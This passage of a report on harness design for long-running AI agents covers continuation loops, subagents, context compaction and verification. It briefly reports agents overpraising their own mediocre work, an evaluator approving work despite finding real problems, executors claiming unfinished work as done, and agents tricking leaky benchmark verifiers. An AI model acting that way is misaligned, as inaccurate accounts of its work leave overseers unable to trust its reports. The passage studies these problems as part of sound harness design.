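The standard harness already blocked the agent from quitting early and restarted it after crashes, so the experiment compares ways of continuing and doesn't measure how much continuing itself helps. Li and colleagues come closer to measuring that. When they added an outer loop that set the agent to work again on unfinished units, the share of projects that Opus 4.7 completed in Claude Code rose from 17% to 25%. Nearly every other combination of model and harness also improved, though the extra rounds used more computation.

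They also report a much worse result for the Ralph loop, which completed 7.8% of projects, compared with 18% and 21% for two goal modes. But the runs don't seem to have covered the same projects, since no whole number of projects out of 112 comes to 7.8%. EdgeBench is the better guide because it gave each method the same tasks, models and time. Its results suggest that well-kept files can replace the conversation on many tasks, but not all.

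### Subagents

A subagent is a separate model session that the main agent starts for one part of the work. It receives a description of that part and returns only its result, so the dead ends it explored never enter the main agent's context window. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

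Subagents are well suited to searching for facts because one search rarely interferes with another. Programming is harder to divide because a subagent may break a constraint that its task description leaves out, and its short report may omit a side effect that matters elsewhere. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which divide a project among many subagents. The workflows completed 24% of projects, the most of the four methods compared, but they also broke earlier work slightly more often per run than any other method. When the subagents return, the main agent still needs a reliable record of what is complete.

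### LongHorizon-Harness: a record that only audits can change

Ma and colleagues built LongHorizon-Harness around such a record. It divides the work among three roles, normally played by the same model. A manager keeps the record and chooses the next subtask, but has no access to the computer. An executor carries out the subtask in a new session of up to 30 minutes, using an existing harness such as Claude Code. An auditor then inspects the result, using tools that let it view files and screens but not change them.

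The record contains requirements from the original task, files the agent has produced and facts about the environment. Each entry is marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager marks an entry as completed only when the audit supports it, even if an executor claims to have finished. After each round, the manager either issues another subtask or ends the loop with DONE if the audited record satisfies the task, BLOCKED if no permitted action would help, or ASK if a person has to supply information or permission. The loop is also limited to 25 rounds.

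In one pair of runs, an agent using Claude Code alone noticed that a dialog box in Wireshark, a network-analysis program, wasn't responding. But that observation stayed buried in a growing history, and the agent returned to the same dialog for more than 400 steps. In the other run, LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence, and later executors collected it. The score was 0.59 with Claude Code alone and 0.92 with LongHorizon-Harness.

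The main results hold the model fixed:

| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | LongHorizon-Harness | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | own runs with Claude Code |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | own runs with Claude Code |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | official result, screen control only |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | screen control only |

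The first two comparisons are the most trustworthy because Ma and colleagues used the same model on both sides, with Claude Code as the agent. On OSWorld, only their harness could use the command line, so those gains partly reflect better tools. On the 34 tasks with Opus 4.7, the harness completed eight that the baseline had failed and failed three that the baseline had completed.

They also note that 80.7% is nearly double the best official WeaveBench result, 41.2% for Opus 4.7 with Claude Code. That comparison is much weaker. Their agents had full administrator rights on the test machine, and the official ones didn't. Even their baseline, which probably used a weaker model, beat the official Opus result.

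WeaveBench consists of 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work, and counts a task as passed at a score of 0.8 or more. The average score rose less than the pass rate, from 0.70 to 0.84. On the 17 game tasks, almost all of Qwen's gain came from six on which the baseline had scored nearly zero. Some of that gain could be luck, since a task that went badly wrong once will often go better on a second attempt with any harness. But it also fits the design's purpose, which is to rescue stuck runs.

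Part of the gain may come from more computation. LongHorizon-Harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On the games, it tripled Qwen's token use and cut Opus 4.7's by a third. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of repair. The manager, which keeps the record, used only 2% to 8% of the tokens, while the auditor, which checks it, used 19% to 38%.

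An audited record can still be wrong. When a task's success criterion is hidden or ambiguous, the auditor can confirm a result based on a misreading of the task. It can also confirm outdated information if the record doesn't prioritize the user's more recent statements.

### When more structure hurts

LongHorizon-Harness did little to improve results in several short analytical categories on Terminal-Bench, and made some worse. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for such results. Each stage a harness prescribes shortens the remaining work but also adds a step the agent has to get right.

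Suppose a harness prescribes the first *m* stages of a task and leaves the rest to the agent. Let each stage cover an amount *s* of the total work *L*. If *P* is the chance of success, their model gives

−ln *P* = *m* · *c* + *r*(*L* − *m* · *s*)

Here *c* is the negative logarithm of the chance that a prescribed stage succeeds, and *r* is the same quantity for the agent finishing the remaining work alone. Another stage is worth adding only if it lowers *r* by more than *c*. Suppose a task has ten possible stages, each with a 95% chance of success when the harness prescribes it. Suppose also that the agent alone would finish the whole task 50% of the time, and the work left after the first three stages 80% of the time. The chance of finishing the task is then 50% with no prescribed stages, 69% with the first three prescribed, and 60% with all ten.

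The size of the stages matters too. Wang and colleagues simulated agents that had to reach a total of 100 by adding random numbers of a typical size, with a limited number of draws per stage. Agents ran out of draws if the stages were too large. If the stages were smaller than the typical number, agents couldn't stop at the right place, and small errors accumulated. A programming agent that would normally change three related files together has a similar problem if its plan requires a finished, tested result after each file. The plan prevents it from changing the files together, which may be the only approach that works.

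The same pattern appeared with a real agent on Terminal-Bench 2. The pass rate rose as the number of workflow steps increased from one to six, then fell as it increased to ten. The best number probably depends on the agent and the tasks. In the simulations, stronger agents did best with fewer prescribed stages.

Detailed instructions can also lead a model to make more unsupported statements. Wang and colleagues varied the number of instructions a model received in a chart-reading task. As they added instructions, the rate of unsupported statements stayed at about 35% when the instructions directed the model to the evidence in the chart, but rose from 20% to nearly 90% when the instructions favoured compliance over evidence.

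The proposed remedy is a partial harness, which prescribes only the first steps. On one Terminal-Bench task about scheduling requests to a language model, an agent given a full ten-step workflow kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. When given only the first three steps (read the inputs, find the feasible sizes and choose shared shapes), the agent planned the rest itself and completed the task. This is only one case, and the formula also assumes that prescribed stages don't change how the agent behaves elsewhere.

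In a follow-up to its November 2025 harness, Anthropic added a planner that expands a short request into a full product specification. Without the planner, the agent built less ambitious applications. Anthropic told the planner to describe what to deliver and to avoid technical detail, because an early mistake in the detail would spread through everything built on it. Before each stage, the building agent and a separate evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. For one level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the division into stages, and the building agent worked coherently for over two hours without it.

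## How an agent's context is managed

Because the model retains no information between calls, whatever the harness drops from the context window is missing from every later step. Some current models have windows of a million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*, which is about 753,000 tokens according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). A long attempt can still exceed that limit, and filling a large window has drawbacks.

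### Why a large window is not enough

Desai and colleagues report that the median attempt on SWE-Marathon used 7.6 million tokens. Most of these tokens were history that was sent again, but the history can also outgrow a large context window. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, the history fills a million-token window by step 200. Token use also depends heavily on the harness. With Claude Opus 4.7, the median was 4.4 million tokens in the open-source harness Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code.

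Each new token costs more to generate as the context grows, because the model has to take all the earlier text into account. Belcak and colleagues measured how quickly the same hardware served three open-weight models. Going from a 16,000-token window to a 256,000-token window multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2 and by 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Users often don't notice the increase, because providers quote a fixed price per token.

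A model's accuracy also tends to fall as its context grows, which researchers call context rot. An early result, known as "lost in the middle", showed that models overlooked facts placed in the middle of a long input. Those models are now outdated, and they only had to find facts in a fixed text, whereas an agent's context grows as it works.

The most informative recent measurement for agents comes from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026). It has 15 tasks, such as collecting a student's exam dates from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of information in the environment grows. Zeng and colleagues measured this amount as the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000. They ran 75 test cases at each of seven sizes, and a script checked the final result. These are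 the success rates (in %) of four of the seven models at five of the sizes:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Some of the failures look like carelessness. One agent searched a shop for products that met certain criteria, fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

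Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 one of 130,000, so in the largest environments the harness had to cut the oldest text from their context. Those cuts probably don't explain the decline of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose windows hold 400,000 and about a million tokens. But a larger environment can also contain more work. For example, a student with more courses has more exams to find, and missing one exam fails the task. The measured decline is therefore probably larger than length alone would cause.

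Newer models may also cope better with long contexts. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about graphs surrounded by unrelated text. As the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, but neither change was statistically significant. However, the comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, and most of the decline on LOCA-bench had already happened by that length. It also doesn't involve a growing record of the model's own actions.

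The number of steps can matter more than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them older, on sequences of up to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the models had the full history, and by about half when they had a shortened one. These sequences were probably too short for context rot to matter much, but the results show that removing history can hurt performance.

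### Shortening tool output

Zeng and colleagues tested several remedies with an environment of 128,000 tokens (success rates in %):

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Memory files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

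One test case is worth 1.3 points, so many of the differences amount to a few cases. The test of compaction was also weak for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, because the harness compacted their histories only at 200,000 tokens, and their runs without compaction averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, respectively.

The simplest way to free space in an agent's context is to shorten old tool results or replace them with a brief note. The agent keeps its own messages and the record of its actions, but loses the details of what it saw. How much this matters depends on whether it can retrieve them again. It can reopen a file, but it can't get back a web page that has since changed.

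*When the harness decides success* (2026) cites an experiment on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which crudely removing old history cut the success rate from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the agent's plan in view did not restore the original rate. Results are better in programming, where much of what the agent saw is still in the files. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites a finding that agents solved as many tasks with old tool results hidden as with a model summarising them, and that hiding them cost roughly half as much as leaving the history alone.

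Zeng and colleagues found that every model they tried did better when it called tools from code, which keeps intermediate results out of the context window. They suggest that code also helps models explore more systematically, for instance by fetching every page of a product list instead of just the first. Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with their version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's.

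An agent's old reasoning can also be removed from its context. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all earlier reasoning raised an agent's average score on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718, and a method that chose what to delete reached 0.738. Some of this gain may be luck, since deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the score, to 0.680. The gain from deleting all the reasoning came mainly from security tasks, while scores on programming tasks barely changed.

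### Compaction

Compaction keeps the main points of the work in far fewer tokens, but it loses the exact wording and anything the model leaves out of the summary.

For example, an agent might have a 200,000-token window, add 5,000 tokens per step, and replace its whole history with a 10,000-token summary whenever the window is full. The first compaction comes after step 40. The summary leaves room for 38 more steps, so the next compactions come after steps 78, 116, 154 and so on. A 500-step session has 13 compactions, the last after step 496, when the 10,000-token summary covers nearly 2.5 million tokens of work.

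Suppose the agent discovers at step 12 that a supplier's system rejects orders without a postcode, but the first summary omits this. The model writes the second summary from the first one and steps 41 to 78. The detail will therefore be missing from the second summary and the eleven after it unless the agent comes across it again, perhaps through another rejected order.

A detail can also be kept in the first summary and lost in a later one. If each summary has a 90% chance of preserving it, a detail from the first 40 steps has about a 25% chance (0.9^13) of remaining after 13 summaries. If each summary has a 99% chance of preserving it, the chance that it remains is about 88%.

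But compaction greatly reduces the number of tokens the model has to read. The 500 calls in this example contain about 53 million tokens in total, not counting the calls that write the summaries. Without compaction, and with a window large enough for the whole history, they would contain 626 million.

In *T1* (2026), which describes the training of command-line agents, a faulty setting caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The agents had to continue with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already completed, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

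Harnesses usually compact the context before the window is full. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the usual triggers, a nearly full window or a fixed number of turns, don't depend on what the agent is doing at that moment. Compaction might therefore interrupt a half-finished investigation.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage approach in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Their harness removed bulky old tool results when the history reached 60% of the usable window, and wrote a summary only if the history still reached 85%. This approach was about as accurate as the other methods they tried, and the cheapest in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

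Belcak and colleagues found that frequent compaction did little harm, although the arithmetic above suggests it should be risky. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six agent benchmarks, with context limits of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points compared with keeping the full history. When they compacted after every action, Opus 4.5 stayed at about 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, and rose from 47.2% to 51.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.0 and 3.3 points on the same two benchmarks, respectively.

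However, these tasks are shorter than those in SWE-Marathon. With the full history, the median context on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most runs with the 48,000-token limit probably never compacted. Compacting after every action is a tougher test, but even then the agent could reread its edits in the project's files.

### Context resets

A context reset starts a new session from handover files, as in Anthropic's harness for long projects. The agent updates these files as it works, instead of writing a summary all at once. The new session has no access to observations or reasons that the agent didn't write down.

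Resets also clear away old mistakes, which tend to lead to new ones. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting one to three failed actions into the history lowered later success on ALFWorld by about 4 to 9 points. But the next session still needs a record of which approaches failed, or the agent may try them again. A line giving each failed approach and its cause would probably be more useful than the original error messages.

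Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic added context resets to the harness to address this, but Opus 4.5 no longer needed them.

### Retrieval on demand

Retrieval keeps the full record outside the window and gives the model a tool to look things up in it. Belcak and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and may later have to report any one of the results. A fixed-size summary must eventually omit some results, whereas a stored record contains them all and the agent has to read only the one it needs. Anthropic's hosted agents store every event in a log outside the window, and the model can request part of that log, such as the events just before a certain action.

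But an agent has to detect that information is missing before it can retrieve it. Fan and colleagues gave agents a tool for recalling tool results that the harness had removed. In 36 of 64 settings, no agent used it. In matched comparisons, average accuracy was 0.36 points lower with the tool than without it, which is effectively no difference.

Retrieval seems to work better for long documents, perhaps because the agent knows from the task that the documents exist. Belcak and colleagues compared agents that read selectively from files against models that received the whole input in the prompt. Across seven benchmarks, the change in accuracy from selective reading ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, which may account for part of its largest gains.

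Looking up parts of a tool's output, instead of receiving the output in the prompt, does not help every model. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) compares the two methods on questions that require a chemistry simulator. With lookup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 55% fewer tokens and was about equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.2%.

### External memory

External memory consists of notes that the agent writes and can read again later, even in another session. It preserves only what the agent chose to record. Keeping notes takes extra calls, and an error in a note persists until the agent corrects it. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, memory files raised the number of successes out of 75 by seven for Gemini 3 Flash and by four for GPT-5.2, but lowered it by two for DeepSeek-V3.2.

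### Subagents and learned methods

Subagents keep the main agent's history short, but they hide everything except their results. They can also waste context if the model uses them badly. When Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which offers subagents and compaction, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs the model started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself after using up much of its context.

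Training could teach models to manage their history better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes one proposal, called Context-Folding. The model opens a branch for a subtask, works in it, and then replaces the whole branch with a short summary. Each summary covers only one finished piece of work, but it can still omit details from the branch.

A recursive language model (RLM) stores a long text as data in a programming environment, where the model writes code to search it, cut it up and call further models on the pieces. The full text remains available, but the answer depends on the model writing a good search. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trained models on short versions of six tasks and tested them on longer ones. On the longer versions, a model in an RLM or a similar harness that keeps context outside the window often did better than the same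 model without one.

Models can also learn a poor method. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a model to spread a long document over several agents. When the task was to find the most common words in a text, the model combined the agents' results in a way that lost information, and accuracy fell as the document grew. Even good general-purpose harnesses can help with one long text and hurt with another. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol picked out an unusual memo 44% of the time when given the text directly, 100% in mini-swe-agent, and 10% in the harness OpenCode.

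### When managing the context helps

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The control sent the full history with every call and ended the run when the window was full. The treatment began shortening old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It kept the newest four results whole and the beginning and end of older ones. It also told the model to change its approach when it kept repeating a failing command or reading without editing, and it prevented a few predictable command problems. The number of tasks solved depended strongly on the size of the window:

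| Window (tokens) | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, three other open-weight models also solved more tasks under the treatment, and Devstral's total rose from 22 to 53. But the advantage disappeared with the largest window, which fewer than 1% of runs filled. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from letting the agent keep working. With the smallest window, treated runs took 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for control runs. Lewis tested the changes together, so the separate effects of the shortening and the warnings are unknown. Lewis also didn't compare the treatment with summaries or retrieval. The treatment recovered only about half of the 59 solutions that the control lost when its window shrank from largest to smallest.

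Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with four other models. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the context raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with 128,000 tokens. The larger window also reduced the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed from 78.7% to 8.7%.

However, an experiment by Khanal and colleagues suggests that keeping notes can make agents worse at long tasks. They gave ten open-weight models a scratchpad, and the harness inserted the notes into the system prompt on every turn. The scratchpad helped none of the models on tasks that take people more than half an hour. The score for completed subtasks fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for Kimi K2.5, and from 0.71 to 0.58 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt and four as unaffected, although a drop of 0.03 appears in both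 groups. They blame the steps used to write notes and the context space the notes take up.

The two results are compatible. Lewis's treatment removed text when space was short. Khanal and colleagues' harness added notes to the full history without removing anything, so the notes probably repeated much of what the model could already see. Their harness also limited each attempt to 120,000 input tokens, so any repetition left fewer tokens for the rest of the attempt. Their experiment is good evidence against adding notes to a history that still fits, but weak evidence about notes that replace a history too long to keep.

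SWE-Marathon's data look even worse for compaction. None of the 71 Terminus 2 attempts in which the harness summarised the history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have passed, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone. But the harness summarises only when the history gets long, which is often a sign that the agent is struggling.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives an example of this selection effect. In mini-swe-agent, which doesn't manage its context, 11 of 45 runs overflowed the window. Most of those runs were on tasks that two harnesses with compaction also failed. The SWE-Marathon figures suggest that compaction rarely saves an attempt that is going badly, but they don't show that compaction causes the failure.

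*No Reset* (2026) gives more direct evidence of information loss. Its agents worked through a sequence of programming tasks without a reset, so they could use what they had learned from earlier ones. The harness had to summarise the history repeatedly when the context window was 200,000 tokens, but could keep nearly all of it when the window was a million, as the history grew to about 900,000. The paper concludes from this comparison that compaction discards some of the history that agents rely on to adapt.

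Context management is most useful when a run would otherwise overflow its window, or when a large amount of irrelevant output leads the model to make mistakes. If the history fits and the model still uses it well, summaries can lose information and extra notes add overhead, though a summary may still be worth the risk to save money. When a run is bound to outgrow the window, removing old tool results is a sensible first step if the agent can look them up again. A user's instruction or the reason an approach failed may be impossible to recover, so the harness should keep an exact copy outside the summary.

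## How an agent's work is checked

If a check catches nine errors in ten, an agent can get about ten times as far before an error goes uncaught, but not all work has such a check. Some tasks have a nearly perfect one, while for others the best available check accepts many bad results, which limits what an agent can achieve even with a huge number of attempts.

### When checking is easier than producing

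A sudoku that takes an hour to solve can be checked in a minute, and the gap can be much larger for formal proofs. Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the steps one at a time without knowing how anyone found them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the agent tries again. The checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of being accepted.

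Checking is much harder when there are more cases than anyone can try. In the postage example, a programmer can confirm in seconds that the shop charges no postage on an order of exactly 50 euros, but confirming that it charges the right postage on every possible order requires understanding all the code involved, which may take as long as writing it.

Some qualities have no clear test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives the example of documentation, which is hard to grade automatically because it is ordinary prose. Other work can't be checked right away, such as a sales forecast before the sales figures are in.

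### Kinds of verifier

The strongest verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq, because they almost never accept an invalid proof. But a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, which may differ from the one they meant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

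If a trusted program already does the job, a harness can run it and the agent's program on the same inputs and compare the results. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues compare the agents' C compiler with the established compiler gcc in 896 tests, and the agents' version of a Java analysis tool with the original in 68,186. Nobody has to work out the right answers, because the old program supplies them. But the comparison covers only the inputs someone tries, and it rewards the new program for copying the old one's bugs.

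A test suite pairs chosen inputs with the results that a person or a model expects. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that tests treat the code as a black box and are less comprehensive than a proof checker. Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists several causes in the original SWE-bench, including tests that demanded one particular solution and tests that could fail because of the operating system. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, which can make them too strict for other valid solutions.

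An agent can also check a finished product by operating it as a customer would. Desai and colleagues use this method alongside ordinary tests on four of the five product copies in SWE-Marathon. The final score is the lower of the two results, so a spreadsheet program with correct arithmetic and an unusable screen still fails. This method can miss bugs because the agent may not open the menu where the bug is, or may not recognise the bug when it sees it.

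A model judge reads the work and scores it against written criteria, called a rubric. It can assess qualities that tests miss, such as whether an explanation is clear. But its verdicts depend on the wording of the rubric. A judge that only reads a program may also not notice that the program doesn't run.

An agent's opinion of its own work is the weakest form of verification. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The bias is worst in subjective work such as design, where no test can show that the agent is wrong. Anthropic doesn't establish the cause, but one likely reason is that the session's context still contains the reasoning behind the work, so a misunderstanding that led to an error will also make the error look right.

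This ranking is only a rough guide, because a thorough test suite can be a better verifier than a comparison with an old program on a few inputs.

### What false passes do to repeated attempts

Suppose a share *q* of an agent's attempts is correct. The verifier accepts all correct work, and it accepts wrong work with probability *f*. Out of *N* attempts, it then accepts *qN* correct ones and *f*(1 − *q*)*N* wrong ones. The share of accepted work that is correct is

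*q* / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*))

If *f* is 0.1 and 30% of attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts produce 300 correct results and 70 false passes, so 81% of the accepted work is correct. On a harder task where only 2% of attempts are correct, they produce 20 correct results and 98 false passes, and the share falls to 17%. The table gives the share for several false-pass rates:

| Correct attempts | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.001 |
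|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so allowing more attempts doesn't make the accepted work more likely to be correct. It only makes it more likely that some attempt passes. Suppose a harness keeps trying the hard task until an attempt passes. With *f* at 0.1, it stops after 8.5 attempts on average, and the result is wrong 83% of the time. With a perfect verifier, it would need 50 attempts on average, but the result would always be correct.

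*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) established this limit for repeated sampling and tested it on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The study used the original tests as the verifier and much larger hidden test suites to check whether accepted answers were correct. Weaker models gave false passes more often than stronger ones, so *f* depends on the model as well as the verifier. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

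False passes can also do damage, for example when a company releases faulty code. If a correct result has a value of 1 and a false pass does harm *c*, accepting whatever passes is worthwhile only when *q* is greater than *c* · *f*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the agent is right and *f* is the probability that a wrong result passes. When *f* is 0.1, an agent that is right 30% of the time is worth using as long as the harm from a false pass is less than about 4.3 times the value of a correct result. For an agent that is right 2% of the time, the limit is about 0.2 times that value.

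Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation cost nothing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, on which a solution that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. When accepting a wrong solution did enough harm, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

Those models are now outdated, but the formula applies to any model, and leaky verifiers are still common. Desai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that more than 15% of the tasks in five major benchmarks for command-line agents have verifiers that agents can trick.

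One remedy is to combine checks. If two verifiers each accept a tenth of wrong work and their mistakes are independent, both would accept only a hundredth of it. On the task with 2% correct attempts, that would raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 17% to 67%. A second session of the same model would help less, because it would probably miss many of the same errors as the first.

### Anthropic's separate evaluator

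In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with a planner, a generator that does the building, and a separate evaluator that checks the generator's work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) identifies Prithvi Rajasekaran as the engineer behind the work. The evaluator was still lenient, because it was a model judging a model's work, but Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output.

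The first experiments were on web design. Rajasekaran wrote criteria for overall design quality, originality, technical craft and usability, and gave more weight to the first two because Claude was already good at the others. Examples with detailed scores showed the evaluator how to apply the criteria. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it, and wrote a critique for the generator. A run had 5 to 15 rounds of this and took up to four hours.

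Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs. A phrase about "museum quality" made them look more alike. Even the first version, before any feedback, was better than what the model produced without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good work looks like.

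For complete applications, the evaluator clicked through the running program and tested its interface, server functions and database. A stage failed if its score on any criterion fell below a set threshold. In early runs, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real problems, it decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its prompt, so its standards came from a person who could already recognise bad work. It took several rounds of this to make the grading reasonable.

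Rajasekaran then asked a single agent and the full harness to each build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* lists Anthropic's figures. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and its game didn't respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game was playable, though a wall blocked the way through one level.

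This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the full harness also had a planner, which turned the one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten stages. Each setup ran only once, and the $200 would have paid for 22 runs of the single agent. One of those might have produced a working game, although someone would have had to check the runs to find it.

The problems the evaluator found are better evidence of its value. In a later run, a simplified harness with Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. But the evaluator couldn't judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

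With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluation to the end of the run. The evaluator still helped with the hardest parts of a build, but was needless overhead on tasks the model could do reliably alone. The false-pass formula gives a similar result. With *f* at 0.1, checking raises the share of correct work from 30% to 81% on a hard task, but only from 95% to 99.5% on an easy one.

### Three projects with strong verifiers

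In September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that separate groups of agents tried to prove and disprove that the flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one and had the coding agent Codex pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

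Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Finding the proof had required an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In this case, checking the proof was much easier than finding it, since a weaker model did it in about a fifth of the time. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. The check can't settle the dispute over who deserves credit.

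Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, relied on tests much earlier in the process. Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic owns, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

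Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same suite could test both versions. On Linux, it makes almost 1.4 million checks. Agents first translated all 1,448 files without using the suite, and none of the resulting code worked. They next fixed the errors that stopped the code from compiling. After that, they worked mostly on failed tests. The harness ran the tests in batches, saved the error messages and assigned agents to fix the failures. In the first complete run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Every test eventually passed on all six platforms, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running before he merged the port.

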